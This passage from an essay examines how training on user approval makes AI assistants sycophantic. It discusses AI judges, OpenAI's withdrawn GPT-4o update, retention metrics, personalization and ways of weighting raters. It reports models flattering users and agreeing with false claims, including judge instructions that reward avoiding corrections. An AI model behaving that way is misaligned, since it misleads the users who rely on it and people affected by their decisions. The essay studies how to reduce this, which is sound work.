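### Rules, checkable tasks and AI judges

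A company can weaken the third link, from ratings to training, by giving approval less weight. Part of the meal-delivery question has a checkable answer. A developer could write hundreds of business plans, hide a loss in half of them, and reward the assistant for finding those losses and for not inventing any in the other plans. The score wouldn't depend on how a user feels about the answer. But this only tests for flaws the developer thought of, whereas a customer like Ruth may find one that nobody planted.

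Written rules apply more broadly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for well-being to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered sycophancy, deception, health and other subjects. This is a promising sign that developers can train against flattery without waiting for users to object, but the combined count doesn't show how much sycophancy fell.

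Another AI model usually applies the rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the Meta researchers who compared three collections of human choices, also tested whether an AI judge's instructions can teach a model to agree too much. They started with 3,602 values that assistants express in real conversations and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then asked Claude to write grading instructions for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

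For each value, the researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that stressed the value and one with a judge that stressed its opposite. On average, the copies agreed with claims they should have corrected 39.88 per cent of the time when the judge stressed the value and 36.93 per cent when it stressed the opposite, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap for supportiveness was 5.98 points. Training with a neutral judge gave a rate of 37.89 per cent, so about two of the 2.95 points came from stressing the value.

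This effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values to bring it out. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. But the average gap grew from 1.66 points halfway through training to 2.95 at the end, on instructions that many developers would consider harmless. A company that lost its critics and replaced them with an AI judge could still train its assistant to agree too much.

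Better instructions may help. *FIGS* (2026), a test for sycophancy over several turns, tells its judge to ignore warmth and empathy. The judge looks for any sentence that the user could paste or act on and that gives the user credit, praise or a diagnosis beyond what the conversation supports. Calling Dan's plan well thought out would therefore count against the assistant, because he could send that sentence to investors. A kind answer that mentioned the loss on each delivery would pass.

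Several AI judges are no substitute for a panel of people. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge had the narrow task of rating how well adverts fitted into answers, and it matched the average human view more closely than 29 of 36 individual raters did. Adding more people to a group of raters brought its average much closer to the population's, but adding more AI judges helped only a little, perhaps because different models make similar mistakes. Matching the average view also doesn't make a judge a good critic, because a judge that agrees with most people will miss the errors they miss.

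Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges often reject improvements that critics suggested. A company that uses an AI judge to choose between revisions should therefore at least show it the critic's complaint.

AI judges are more useful for finding flattery that nobody reports, because a company can use them even if every user who objected has left. Willison quotes Anthropic's results from a classifier that looked for willingness to push back and for praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25 per cent for those about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality.

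### Letting experts stop a release

Expert review also affects the third link, because it can block a version that current users like. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, then promised that such doubts could stop a future launch.

It also planned an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which interested users would try a model before launch. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique of the company's account, objects that an alpha is in many respects a release, so the model should already be fit for release by then. The volunteers would also be a selected group, unlikely to include many people who have given up on ChatGPT.

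By August 2025, OpenAI had worked with more than 90 physicians on scoring guides for long conversations and was setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) adds that the company "changed how we use feedback", but doesn't explain how, so readers can't tell whether thumbs-up ratings now count for less.

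A veto takes time and gives a few people's tastes a lot of influence. It can also miss gradual change. Suppose reviewers notice flattery only when it rises by five points on some scale, and each new version adds four. After they pass five versions in a row, the assistant will be 20 points more flattering. Comparing every candidate with a fixed older version as well as the latest one would catch this by the second release.

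### What return visits should count for

OpenAI wrote in the same post that it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, but that it still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. People often do return because it is useful, but flattery may also bring them back, and someone who learns to do their own sums has less reason to return. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that companies' tests probably favour retention anyway, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less directly connected to earnings, though it suggests that such tests are still a weak influence on models.

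Ignoring retention would be a mistake, because leaving is one of the few signals critics give. The problem is counting visits instead of people. In the earlier example of a short A/B test, careful users visited on one day in ten, so counting daily visits gave each credulous user five times the weight of a careful one. Counting everyone who visited at least once in a month would include 96 per cent of the careful users and nearly all the credulous ones.

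A company could therefore count only each user's first visit each month, and investigate if that count falls among careful users. It could still raise the count by pleasing people it ought to warn, so even this measure is better used to detect problems than to train the AI.

### A different assistant for each user

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also promised to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Letting Ruth choose a blunt assistant and Dan an encouraging one could break the first link but, as with any tailoring, Ruth's ratings can't correct answers that only Dan sees.

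Personalization can also make those answers worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a series of messages containing questionable claims, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented user sending them. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other user made little difference, so the models seem to have been responding to the match between the person and the claim.

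Even without a profile, the models treated people differently. They agreed inappropriately 34.2 per cent of the time when the message suggested that the user didn't want to hear disagreement, and 14.0 per cent when the user seemed very open to it. The people least likely to check an answer may well be among those the models correct least. The users were invented and the messages were written to provoke agreement, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often they agree inappropriately in ordinary use.

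The researchers suggest withholding or rewriting profiles when a question calls for factual correction. A company could go further and let users choose an answer's tone but not its facts. It could also show people who chose the blunt assistant a sample of the encouraging one's answers, with names and private details removed, and ask them to look for errors. Feedback on answers like Dan's would then include Ruth's judgement again.

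### Whose judgement should count?

All these remedies let Ruth's opinion of the meal-delivery plan influence what Dan hears. Dan might object that he is an adult, he enjoyed the conversation, and he didn't ask a panel to decide what was good for him. On this view, satisfied users know what they want, and a company that overrides them is paternalistic. When one assistant serves hundreds of millions of people, a few experts who dislike warmth could take it away from many users, including some who say a supportive chatbot helped them through isolation or trauma.

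Some tests already account for this objection. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI, tells its judge not to count flattery that the user explicitly requested, for example by writing "be my hype person". Someone who asks for that before a job interview knows the answer will be flattering.

The other side points out that people often regret what pleased them. In the shopping experiment, the regret rate was 64 per cent for the assistant trained on immediate feedback, and some Claude users also wrote that they regretted following its advice. The shopping result is the stronger evidence against trusting satisfaction alone, because it uses the customers' own standard. They wanted a product with a particular feature and the assistant's claims led them to buy one without it, so telling them the truth would not have overridden their wishes.

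Flattery and errors can also harm people who never used the assistant. One participant in the study of delayed ratings relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to colleagues. One of them explained that the policy had been repealed. Dan's investors would be in a worse position than those colleagues, and his satisfaction with the praise can't count as their consent.

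Paternalism is therefore a strong objection to experts dictating an assistant's manner, but a weak one to telling people facts that bear on their own goals or on someone else's money. The *EUDAIMONIA* exemption also covers users who write "always agree with me", which is a harder case. A user may mean this as a request for kindness, then ask a week later whether a plan makes money without realising that the earlier instruction still applies.

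Refusing to give an opinion is also a kind of paternalism. OpenAI says that when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer, but should help them think it through. This leaves the decision with the user but withholds what they asked for. Neither regret nor expert knowledge settles which matters more, so it is reasonable to ask a representative panel.

### When to give accurate raters more weight

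If a question has a right answer, it makes sense to trust people who usually find it. For a choice between two answers, and raters who make their mistakes independently, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $p$ is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If Ruth is right 95 per cent of the time, her weight is 2.94. If Dan is right 60 per cent of the time, his is 0.41, so it takes more than seven people like Dan to outvote her. In practice it should take even more, because their mistakes are not independent when the same flattery misleads them all.

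The formula gives no weight to a rater who scores 50 per cent, and negative weight to anyone who scores lower. This is sensible for factual questions, because someone who is reliably wrong is informative, but absurd for matters of taste. Suppose a company decides that terse answers are correct and tests its raters accordingly. A rater who prefers friendly answers might score 20 per cent, and the formula would then count each of their votes as evidence for the opposite.

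Weighting raters by their accuracy is therefore defensible only if the right answer doesn't depend on the raters' preferences and the accuracy test covers the same subject as the judgement. Skill at catching coding errors doesn't justify giving someone extra votes on medical advice. OpenAI's early practice of hiring raters who agreed with its researchers met the first condition for factual errors, but not for style preferences.

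The labels that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to grade users' claims suggest when to give accurate raters extra weight. They distinguish claims that evidence refutes, claims on which experts disagree, and claims that rest on faith or values. Extra weight for accurate raters suits the first kind. Where experts disagree, a company can weight raters by how well they spot a misquoted study or an omitted objection, but not by which side they take. For the last kind, the company has no accuracy to measure, so each member of a representative panel should have one vote.

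Most advice mixes these kinds of claim, so a company would have to ask about them separately. Ruth should have more say on whether each delivery loses money, because of her record. Dan's vote should count as much as hers on how gently the assistant should break the news.
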